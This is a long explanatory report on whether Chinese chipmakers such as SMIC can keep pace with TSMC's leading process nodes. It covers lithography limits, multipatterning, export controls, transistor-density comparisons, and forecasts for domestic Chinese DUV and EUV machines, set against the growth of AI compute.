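# Can Chinese chip fabrication keep pace with the leading process nodes, and what does the growth of AI compute imply for the gap?

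## Process nodes, AI chips and export controls: the background

Semiconductor fabrication is the manufacture of computer chips on silicon discs. The leading manufacturers print their densest chips with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and export controls have kept those machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories make their best chips with an older generation of equipment.

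The progress of Chinese chipmakers has come to matter because of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train and run AI systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at a time. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), ranks these chips as the most important physical input to AI. A single manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The computing power, or "compute", that Chinese developers can count on therefore depends in good part on what Chinese factories can produce.

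### From wafer to package

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The factory (a "fab") builds circuits on the whole wafer at once, layer by layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle. Machines deposit a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, which works much like a stencil. Developing the resist washes part of it away, and etching then cuts the pattern into the film below. The fab bombards parts of the silicon with ions to change how well they conduct, forming transistors, the electronic switches from which every circuit is built. The fab repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The complete process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months.

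A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen dies to thousands. AI chip wafers are at the low end because chipmakers want as much circuitry as possible on each die, and the equipment allows dies of up to about 850 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so it could hold at most 83 dies of that size, and the round edge wastes several of those. Some of the remaining dies will have defects. The share that works is called the yield, and each defective die is an expensive loss when a wafer holds so few. In the last stage, packaging, the manufacturer tests the dies, mounts the working ones on a base that connects them to the outside, and seals them.

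Most companies that sell AI chips own no fab. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. A design is tied to the foundry's process from the start. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the fab supplies a kit of technical data for one process, and designers spend a year or longer working within it. A firm that loses access to its foundry therefore cannot simply take the same files to another.

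### What a process node is

Chip manufacturers group their processes into generations called process nodes, which they name in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. A smaller number means a later generation, usually with more transistors in the same area. Until the mid-1990s, the number was also the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. This length was about half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both the gate length and the wire spacing by roughly 30 percent, which cut a transistor's area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and let about twice as many fit on a die.

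After that the dimensions diverged, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore recounts in *The Node Is Nonsense*. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a half-distance between wires of 40 nm. The industry's roadmap for 5 nm chips gave 48 nm from gate to gate and 36 nm from wire to wire. Node names can also reflect marketing. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* describes a Samsung "4 nm" process with exactly the same dimensions as the company's 5 nm process.

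Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better measure. A 7 nm chip has about 100 MTr/mm². Density varies within a processor because its small memory cells sit closer together than its logic. Moore cites a test array of such cells on a 5 nm process that reached the equivalent of 286 MTr/mm², well above what a whole processor would reach. Two densities are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula. Density also doesn't measure speed, power consumption or cost, so a process can improve in these ways without becoming denser.

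### Lithography: DUV, immersion and EUV

The size of the smallest features depends above all on the lithography machine. ASML gives the limit as a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ combines the effects of everything else in the process. The physical limit for k₁ in a single exposure is 0.25. To print finer features, a toolmaker can shorten the wavelength or widen the aperture, and a chipmaker can lower k₁ towards this limit.

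Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light of 248 or 193 nm. With only air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which sends the light through a layer of water and raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. The formula then gives a minimum feature size of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Machines using 193 nm light already print features as small as 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*, so there is almost no room to shrink features further with a single exposure.

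Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Lenses would absorb it, so the machines guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. A laser produces the light by vaporising droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The standard EUV machines print features of 13 nm, and the newest print features of 8 nm. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company put more than €6 billion and 17 years of research into the technology.

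The wires of a 5 nm chip repeat every 36 nm, so a wire and the gap beside it together take up less room than one 38 nm feature. An immersion DUV machine cannot print such a pattern in one go, so the fab has to build it up in several passes, which is called multipatterning. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that multipatterning takes immersion DUV down to the 7 nm node. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, began 7 nm production in 2018, a year before chipmakers first used EUV commercially. But every added pass slows production, raises costs and adds another chance of error. Leading fabs now use EUV for the most intricate layers and still print the others with DUV.

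Volume chip production requires lithography that is fast as well as precise. Electron-beam machines can draw extremely fine lines directly onto a wafer, and officials in Hangzhou say a Chinese model can draw lines 8 nm wide. But these machines trace the pattern point by point, and the think tank CSIS, in *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, considers them unsuited to volume production for that reason.

### Inside an AI chip

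The word "chip" can refer to a single die or to the finished package. Epoch AI describes the parts of a packaged AI chip in an analysis of Huawei's chip plans. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory dies beside the logic die, stores the data and feeds it to the logic. Both rest on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with very dense wiring, which carries the data between them. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, has one logic die with 80 billion transistors and 80 gigabytes of HBM. Its successor, Blackwell, combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

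Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, and chip speed in FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A thousand H100s running at that speed for one day would perform 990 trillion × 1,000 × 86,400 operations, or about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. An AI model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Real training runs fall short of the peak speed because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

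Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and with 8-bit numbers the H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when the model's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Without it, the advertised values are halved, according to a footnote in the datasheet (Nvidia, 2024).

For some tasks, memory speed matters just as much as arithmetic speed. The H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from its HBM. To keep its arithmetic units busy with 8-bit work, it has to perform about 590 operations for every byte it fetches. When a chip generates a model's answer piece by piece, it must constantly reread the model from memory and performs fewer operations per byte, so a chip with slow memory may be slower in use than its arithmetic speed suggests.

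To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines a chip's value as its peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by that of an H100. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's speed, so three of them are worth about two H100e. No 8-bit figure has been published for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* assumes twice its 16-bit speed. On that assumption, one 910C is worth a little under 0.8 H100e, and the roughly 600,000 that Huawei produced that year are worth about 460,000. The unit doesn't account for software, memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks it therefore overstates the value of Huawei's chips, since the company's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

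### The companies, and where the leading nodes are

| Company | Home | Role in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Designs the chips that provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Foundry for nearly all leading AI chips |
| Samsung | South Korea | Foundry, and one of three main HBM makers (with SK Hynix and Micron) |
| Intel | United States | Third manufacturer, beside TSMC and Samsung, still pursuing the most advanced nodes |
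| ASML | Netherlands | Only maker of EUV machines, and of almost all immersion DUV machines |
| SMIC | China | Leading Chinese foundry, makes logic dies for Huawei |
| Huawei | China | Designs the Ascend AI chips |
| CXMT | China | Largest Chinese memory maker, now starting on HBM |

The leading side in chip manufacturing is mostly in Taiwan, although people often describe the contest as one between Chinese and American or "Western" chips. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but it started volume production of its 2 nm node in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, in the last quarter of 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025*, 2025). On an earnings call in 2026, the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, reaffirmed Taiwan as the main base for such work (DIGITIMES, *TSMC enters 2nm mass production, scales 3nm capacity*). The Chinese side has also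 used foreign components. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### Export controls, 2019 to 2024

The controls began with lithography in 2019, when the United States pushed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. No EUV machine has entered the country since.

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce went much further, with two rules that restricted exports of AI chips, chipmaking tools and software, and limited the help that American companies could give to advanced fabs in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules by the military uses of high-end chips. *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), by the law firm Gibson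 Dunn, described "an effective embargo". Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2022), reported that officials at a briefing a few days later linked the rules to a remark by the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Such a policy can succeed even if Chinese chips improve every year, as long as the leading chips elsewhere improve as fast.

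The United States tightened its chip export rules in 2023. Dutch rules also began to cover the more advanced immersion DUV machines that year, and later rounds of controls blocked more models and reduced the number of Chinese fabs that may import them. These limits came late in one respect, because China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. SMIC made its 7 nm chips on ASML DUV machines bought before the restrictions. Some Chinese buyers can still get one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di.

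In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to HBM, but Chinese firms had already stocked up on foreign memory. Washington has since both tightened and loosened its rules on sales of finished AI chips. Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs struggle to reach denser nodes, and the limits on DUV machines restrict how many wafers they can process at their existing nodes. A shortage of HBM can leave working logic dies without the memory they need to become AI chips.

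### What "keeping pace" can mean

A claim that China is catching up in chips may be about the best process its fabs can run. TSMC had 7 nm in production in 2018 and now produces at 2 nm, while SMIC's best process is between 7 and 5 nm. The natural measures of this gap are transistor density and the time lag, which is the number of years until the trailing side reaches the leader's current level.

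The same claim may also be about volume, which a working process does not guarantee. A foundry can produce a working chip on a new node, and even supply it for a phone, long before it can make millions of large dies at a tolerable yield. Volume depends on how many machines the fab has, how many wafers it starts each month, what share of the dies work, and whether there is memory to go with them.

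Chips matter to AI developers for the compute they provide, which is roughly the number of chips times the performance of each, so a gap in numbers and a gap in performance multiply. The rivalry between the United States and China depends on each side's compute relative to the other's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, about a quarter as many. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), the estimate is 880,000 against 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so domestic production does not account for all the compute they can access. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of all the AI compute sold since 2022 at about 10 percent, including its own chips.

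The total compute of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a Chinese manufacturer doubled its output of compute in a year, its share of the world's new compute would still fall by a fifth.

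## How far China's best process is behind the leading ones

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's N6, which entered volume production in 2020. N+3 has about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest AI chips. SMIC reached this density without EUV by building up its finest layers in a long series of steps, and each further gain in density will need more steps.

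### Why one exposure is not enough

The finest layers of a chip are mostly parallel lines, such as wires. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. Engineers usually rate a lithography machine by the half-pitch, which is the critical dimension in the Rayleigh criterion (k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture).

In volume production, k₁ stays a little above its physical limit of 0.25. At a k₁ of 0.28, an immersion DUV machine has a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, so the lines repeat every 80 nm. A standard EUV machine has a smaller aperture, 0.33, but a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm. At a k₁ of 0.3, its half-pitch is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm, so the lines repeat about every 25 nm.

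The densest layers of a 7 nm-class chip lie between these two values. On TSMC's N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process, the tightest wires repeat about every 40 nm, which is a half-pitch of 20 nm. To print them in one exposure, an immersion machine would need a k₁ of 20 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.14. Better masks or resists cannot bring k₁ that far below the limit. An EUV machine needs a k₁ of 0.49 for the same wires, which leaves a wide margin.

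### How multipatterning gets round the limit

The simplest way around the machine's limit is to expose the layer twice. The fab prints every second line at a pitch of 80 nm and etches it, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the limit, and together they give a pitch of 40 nm. The difficulty is aligning the two exposures. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm too far to the right, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

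Self-aligned double patterning avoids this error by printing the lines only once:

1. The fab prints sacrificial lines 80 nm apart and trims them to a narrower width.
2. It coats them with a thin, even film, which covers their tops and sides.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides.
4. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls stand 40 nm apart.
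5. It uses the walls as a mask to etch the layer below.

For quadruple patterning, the fab uses the walls as a new set of sacrificial lines and repeats the coating, etching and removal. Each printed line becomes four, and the pitch falls to a quarter of what the machine printed.

The position of each line now depends on the thickness of a film, so unevenness in the film shifts the lines or changes their width. The method also produces only long, unbroken lines. A circuit needs wires that start and stop, so the fab has to cut the lines with further exposures, and each cut must hit the right line without touching its neighbour. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that such placement errors get worse as chipmakers push multipatterning further.

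The extra steps also take time. If a layer needs three exposures (one for the lines and two for the cuts) where EUV would need one, a lithography machine completes that layer on only a third as many wafers per day as it would with one exposure. The additional coating and etching occupy other machines and keep each wafer in the fab longer.

### SMIC's steps from N+1 to N+3

SMIC was shipping chips from its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022. Its successor, N+2, became widely known in late 2023 through the Kirin 9000s, the processor in a new Huawei phone. Huawei had been among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process until export controls ended that business in late 2020, so when it returned to using its own phone chips, they were made on a process one generation older. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone chips, then launched the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights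 identified that chip's process as N+3.

All three processes belong to the 7 nm class, although their names suggest three generations. The change from N+2 to N+3 is still substantial. The most detailed public measurements come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ahmad and Wagner found that the height of standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic, had shrunk by 9.5 percent, as had the spacing between transistor gates. A cell therefore takes up about 82 percent of its former area (0.905 × 0.905), and 22 percent more cells fit on a die of the same size. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC achieved this with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. Ahmad and Wagner also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, on the government's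 instructions.

### What the Kirin 9030 teardown measured

Ahmad and Wagner's team examined cross-sections of a Kirin 9030 Pro under an electron microscope and, for comparison, did the same with the Helio G99, a chip for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. They calculated both densities with a formula that weights a simple logic gate at 60 percent and a more complex cell that stores a bit at 40 percent. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per mm² by this measure, and N6 has 107.7 million. TSMC uses EUV for several layers of N6, as Tom's Hardware notes in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, and SMIC uses none.

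SMIC's 5 percent advantage comes entirely from the height of the cells. Gates are 57 nm apart on both processes, but a cell is 228 nm high on N+3 and 240 nm on N6. SMIC saves height by placing the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate, a technique that TSMC doesn't use on N6. The measurements come from only a handful of cuts through each chip, and some of the features are a few nanometres in size, so a 5 percent difference is best read as rough equality.

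The measurements also show where SMIC needs multipatterning:

| Layer of N+3 | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| M0 (wires inside a cell) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| M1 | 38 nm | Double patterning |
| M2 (first wires between cells) | 40 nm | Double patterning |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

These methods match what the resolution formula predicts. To make M1 by double patterning, SMIC has to print lines 76 nm apart, a half-pitch of 38 nm, which is about the finest immersion machines can print. Double patterning M0 would require a printed half-pitch of 32.5 nm, below the physical limit of about 36 nm, so SMIC has to start with lines about 130 nm apart and divide the spacing by four. On N6, double patterning is enough for the corresponding wires.

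The 32.5 nm pitch attracted attention because it is tighter than the 36 nm of Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their title and then called it incomplete. M0 wires only make connections within a cell, and Intel can space them further apart because it has moved the power supply to the back of the chip. By the same density formula, N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's densest 18A cells.

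N+3 does worse on energy. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 W. Apple's current low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 W, which makes it about 5.4 times as efficient. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design, which does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021, but the process also contributes. Newer TSMC processes need less voltage for a given speed and leave room for more transistors, which designers can use for wider cores and larger caches. SMIC also seems to offer a narrower choice of cells. TSMC's customers can use larger, faster cells where a circuit would otherwise be too slow, whereas the team found only one type in the Kirin's logic.

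### The distance to TSMC's current and planned nodes

TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, has about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. That is 1.98 times the density of N+3. TSMC already sells 2 nm wafers, which accounted for 3 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, according to 蘇's *台積財報速評* (2026). Shipments of 2 nm chips had grown enough to lower the company's profit margin, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

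Two more TSMC nodes are due by the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) puts volume production of A16, a 1.6 nm-class process for AI and other high-performance chips, in 2027 and that of A14 in 2028. A16 production has slipped from 2026 because, TSMC says, the process will be ready that year but customers will not need volume until 2027. On an earnings call in October 2026, TSMC kept to its schedule for A14, with trial production in 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. A refinement called A13 is due in 2029, and TSMC (2026) says it will further improve efficiency and performance.

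SMIC has no comparable public roadmap. The figures for N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of what the company could do with the techniques still available to it. N+4 would have cells 198 nm high and gates 54 nm apart, giving a density of 137.8 MTr/mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. N+5 would move power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer and reach 163.6 MTr/mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for the Ascend 970, an AI chip due in late 2028.

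| Process | Foundry | Volume production | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N6 | TSMC | 2020 | 107.7 |
| N+3 | SMIC | 2025 | 113.4 |
| N+4 (projected) | SMIC | perhaps 2028 | 137.8 |
| N+5 (projected) | SMIC | no date | 163.6 |
| N3P | TSMC | 2024 | about 224 |
| A16 | TSMC | 2027 | more than 250 |

The A16 value follows from Epoch AI's estimate that two stacked layers would together exceed 500 MTr/mm².

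Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead over SMIC in density through 2030. SMIC could keep the gap from widening without EUV because TSMC's density gains have become small. A14 will have 23 percent more logic density than 2 nm, and A16 only 7 to 10 percent more chip density than N2P, an enhanced 2 nm process. SMIC's step from N+3 to N+4 would add about 21 percent. TSMC is getting more of its improvement in power consumption, where A14 should save 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, so the gap in efficiency can grow even if the density ratio stays steady. Epoch AI also assumes that A16 and A14 arrive a year later than TSMC plans, so its estimate may slightly understate TSMC's lead.

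### Claims of Chinese 5 nm chips

The Kirin 9030 prompted one of several rounds of reports that China makes 5 nm chips. Before the teardowns, observers guessed that it was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved N+2 chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, found SMIC's N+3 process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the same firm's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. Both descriptions can be true, but the second could easily lead to headlines about Chinese 5 nm production.

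The gap is clearer when measured by density. If TSMC's 5 nm process has about 138 million transistors per mm² by SemiAnalysis's formula, SMIC's N+3 is about a fifth of the way from TSMC's N6 to 5 nm. SMIC would have to raise its density by about another 21 percent to match 5 nm.

In June 2026, *New Kirin SoC In The Mate 90 Said To Match TSMC's 3nm* (Sohail, 2026) repeated a rumour that Huawei's next phone chip would match TSMC's 3nm process. Huawei's density figures, 238 MTr/mm² for its 2026 chip against 224 for TSMC's N3P, are weak evidence for this. Huawei counts the transistors in two stacked layers against the area of one, and it uses a formula that gives higher densities. It reports 155 MTr/mm² for its 2025 chip, but SemiAnalysis measured 113.4. Scaling 238 down in the same proportion gives about 174, well below N3P even with both layers counted.

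The chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in October. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that a lab working for the video channel Geekerwan cut it open and found a computing die made on N+3 stacked on a second die made on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used. Huawei's flagship phone would be the obvious place to use a 5 nm process that was ready for volume production, so the teardown is still fairly good evidence that SMIC didn't have one by the autumn of 2026.

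Other "5 nm" announcements concern different technology. In July a Chinese start-up opened a pilot line for chips made of materials only a few atoms thick and said it aimed to make 5 nm-equivalent chips without EUV by 2029 (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). That target is for an experimental technology, so it doesn't show what SMIC can produce now.

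### The lag in years

How many years SMIC is behind depends on what one counts:

| Measure | SMIC | Leading side | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 nm-class chips | 2022 | 2018 | 4 years |
| Density of N+3 | 2025 | 2020 | 5 years |
| First 5 nm-class chips | none by late 2026 | 2020 | 6 years so far |
| Energy efficiency of phone and laptop cores | 2025 chip | 2020 chip still ahead | more than 5 years |

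Measuring from the date of the first chips gives the shortest lag, because it ignores the quality of the process and the number of chips it produced. If SMIC's 7 nm class were dated from the Kirin 9000s of late 2023 instead, the lag would be five years. The lag also grows from one node to the next. SMIC was four years late at 7 nm, and it will be eight years late at 5 nm if N+4 arrives in 2028 with the density of TSMC's 5 nm process.

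SMIC does relatively well on density because a fab can increase it by adding patterning steps, but this doesn't lower the voltage or improve the transistors. On efficiency, Ahmad and Wagner's most telling comparison is between Huawei's 2025 chip, the Kirin 9030, and Apple's M1, a laptop chip that TSMC made on its 5 nm process in 2020. The M1's core is 57 percent faster than the Kirin's fastest core at about the same power. Huawei's chip was more than five years behind on this measure, although the measure reflects Huawei's design as well as SMIC's manufacturing. Efficiency still matters for AI because data centres have to pay for electricity and remove the heat.

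The lags above are measured back to the year when TSMC was where SMIC is now. The lag is longer when measured forward to the year when SMIC would match TSMC's N3P. SMIC raised its density by 22 percent in about two years between N+2 and N+3, or roughly 10 percent a year. At that pace, it would need about seven more years to get from 113 to 224 MTr/mm², and would match N3P in 2032 or 2033, eight years or more after TSMC. If the next step takes three years, as a 2028 date for N+4 implies, the same calculation gives a date around 2036. Both dates assume that SMIC can keep raising its density, but Ahmad and Wagner expect ordinary shrinking to become increasingly unattractive after N+5, at about 164 MTr/mm².

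### Whether DUV can go further

DUV optics can in principle print finer features than N+3 has. Quadruple patterning can divide an 80 nm pitch down to 20 nm, and the tightest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nm apart. An earlier Intel process achieved a gate spacing of 54 nm, the value projected for N+4, without using EUV. The memory maker CXMT announced in September 2026 that it was using quadruple patterning in mass production at a half-pitch of 11.95 nm (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). This shows that Chinese fabs can handle the technique at fine dimensions, but it is weaker evidence for processors, because a memory array repeats one simple pattern millions of times, while logic needs irregular wiring and many more cuts.

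A lack of money is unlikely to stop SMIC soon either. It can sell chips that cost far more than TSMC's because Chinese AI companies have few other suppliers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's revenue rose 36 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and its profit nearly tripled. Its fabs were running at 93.7 percent of capacity, and it was raising its prices.

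The case against is that the difficulties add up. On N+4 the M2 wires would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35, which is too tight for double patterning. M1 would also need quadruple patterning, unless SMIC gave up some routing flexibility. Each of these layers would then need more masks and more precise alignment, and an error in any layer can ruin the die. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own but expect the step as a whole to take longer and cost more than the last one. Even N+3 may be hard to make well. Tom's Hardware quoted Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" from its tight metal pitch.

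SMIC can charge customers more to cover higher costs, but that doesn't give it more machine time. N+4 would put about 21 percent more transistors on each wafer than N+3. If N+3 took 40 immersion exposures per wafer and N+4 took 50, a fab limited by its lithography machines would process 20 percent fewer wafers on N+4. Its total output of transistors would then fall by about 3 percent, even if the yield held. The denser process would still make sense for phones, where space and battery life matter, but for AI chips SMIC might get more computing power by staying on N+3. Additional machines would ease this constraint. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) puts the number of new Chinese-built machines at only about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

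A DUV process with the density of TSMC's 5 nm node therefore looks achievable by about the end of the decade. N+5 is much more doubtful because it combines the hardest patterning with new steps for thinning the wafer and wiring it from the back, and SMIC has not yet shown any of these in a product. Even if N+5 succeeded, it would have less than three quarters of the density TSMC's N3P already offers.

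## When China could build its own lithography machines

Chinese-built immersion DUV machines would free SMIC from the limits on its purchases from ASML, and Chinese-built EUV machines would let it move to much denser nodes. The most detailed public forecast, from June 2026, puts large-scale use in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and towards 2040 for EUV. A Shanghai company has since started making immersion machines in small numbers, which justifies a DUV date about a year earlier.

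### From a light source to a production machine

A lithography machine combines a light source, optics that shape and focus the light, and a stage that moves the wafer very precisely. A company that has built a light source has only one of these parts. A prototype has all three, but it may only produce light or print test patterns. A first working chip shows that the machine has lined up dozens of layers once, perhaps after many failed attempts.

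Chipmakers need machines that do this all day, every day. ASML's current flagship immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns each layer with the one below to within 2.5 nm, a measure called overlay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in Liu (2026), *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, considers it "very difficult" to produce commercially viable machines of this kind that run around the clock for a year.

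ASML needed almost two decades to take EUV through these stages:

| Stage | Year |
|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 |
| Demonstration machines for customers | 2006–2008 |
| First full prototype, the NXE:3100 | 2010 |
| First machine for volume production, the NXE:3400B | 2017 |
| Commercial 7 nm production with EUV at TSMC and Samsung | 2019 |
| Commercial 5 nm production with EUV at TSMC | 2020 |

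The AI Futures Project notes that "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019, so it forecasts large-scale commercial use instead. By its definition, China reaches the DUV milestone when its chipmakers use domestic immersion machines for 7 nm production at that scale, and the EUV milestone when they use domestic EUV machines for 5 nm or denser chips.

### The forecast from ASML's history

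The forecasters match China's best machine to an ASML machine of a particular year. They then add the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to the milestone.

For immersion DUV, they start from a prototype for the 28 nm node that the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng had in 2025. They judge it similar to ASML's machines of 2007. In 2015 ASML brought out the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, and in 2018 TSMC began commercial 7 nm production. This gives two dates:

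2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033

2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036

For EUV, they start from a prototype in Shenzhen that was producing light by early 2025, and compare it with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. The end point is TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020:

2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037

2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039

The AI Futures Project also tried a second method, which counts from when an industry began working on a technology. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, 30 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. China's oldest lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), dates from 2002, so adding 30 years gives 2032. Counting from the first sales of machines with 248 nm light (1991 for ASML, 2011 for SMEE) gives an interval of 27 years and a date of 2038. For EUV, 23 years passed between the founding of an industry consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm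 production. Adding 23 years gives 2038 if the count starts in 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a national goal, or 2044 if it starts in 2021, when Huawei took on a central role.

The two methods agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it seems because they share their end points and both depend on ASML's history. The DUV dates also mix the arrival of a machine with the start of large-scale production. China would have a machine like the NXT:1980Di in 2033, and large-scale production would come later. That step took three years in ASML's case but may take less time in China. TSMC was developing its 7 nm process during those years, whereas SMIC already has one and could move it to a domestic machine as soon as a good enough one existed.

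### The immersion machines of 2026

SMEE's record explains why many in the industry doubt Chinese lithography claims. The company set out in 2002 to build a DUV machine. Its 248 nm model earned about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest, and its 90 nm model, which was a prototype in 2011, has had negligible sales. An executive told Nikkei Asia (*Can China build its own ASML?*) that one chipmaker's SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the fab. CSIS puts SMEE's share of the world market at 4 percent even in its strongest segment, machines for the oldest chips.

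In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a machine with an overlay of 15 nm. On a 7 nm-class layer with gaps 20 nm wide, misplacing the second exposure by 15 nm would leave gaps of 5 and 35 nm. SMEE announced an immersion machine for the 28 nm node in 2023, but no chipmaker has deployed it.

Yuliangsheng has moved faster. It was founded in 2022 and belongs to SiCarrier, a chip toolmaker that grew out of Huawei. By September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which the Financial Times compared to ASML's NXT:1950i from 2008–09.

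On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The next day, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna, which is state-owned and has taken over teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin's source expected the machine to need more testing and thought it was far from matching ASML's models. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines.

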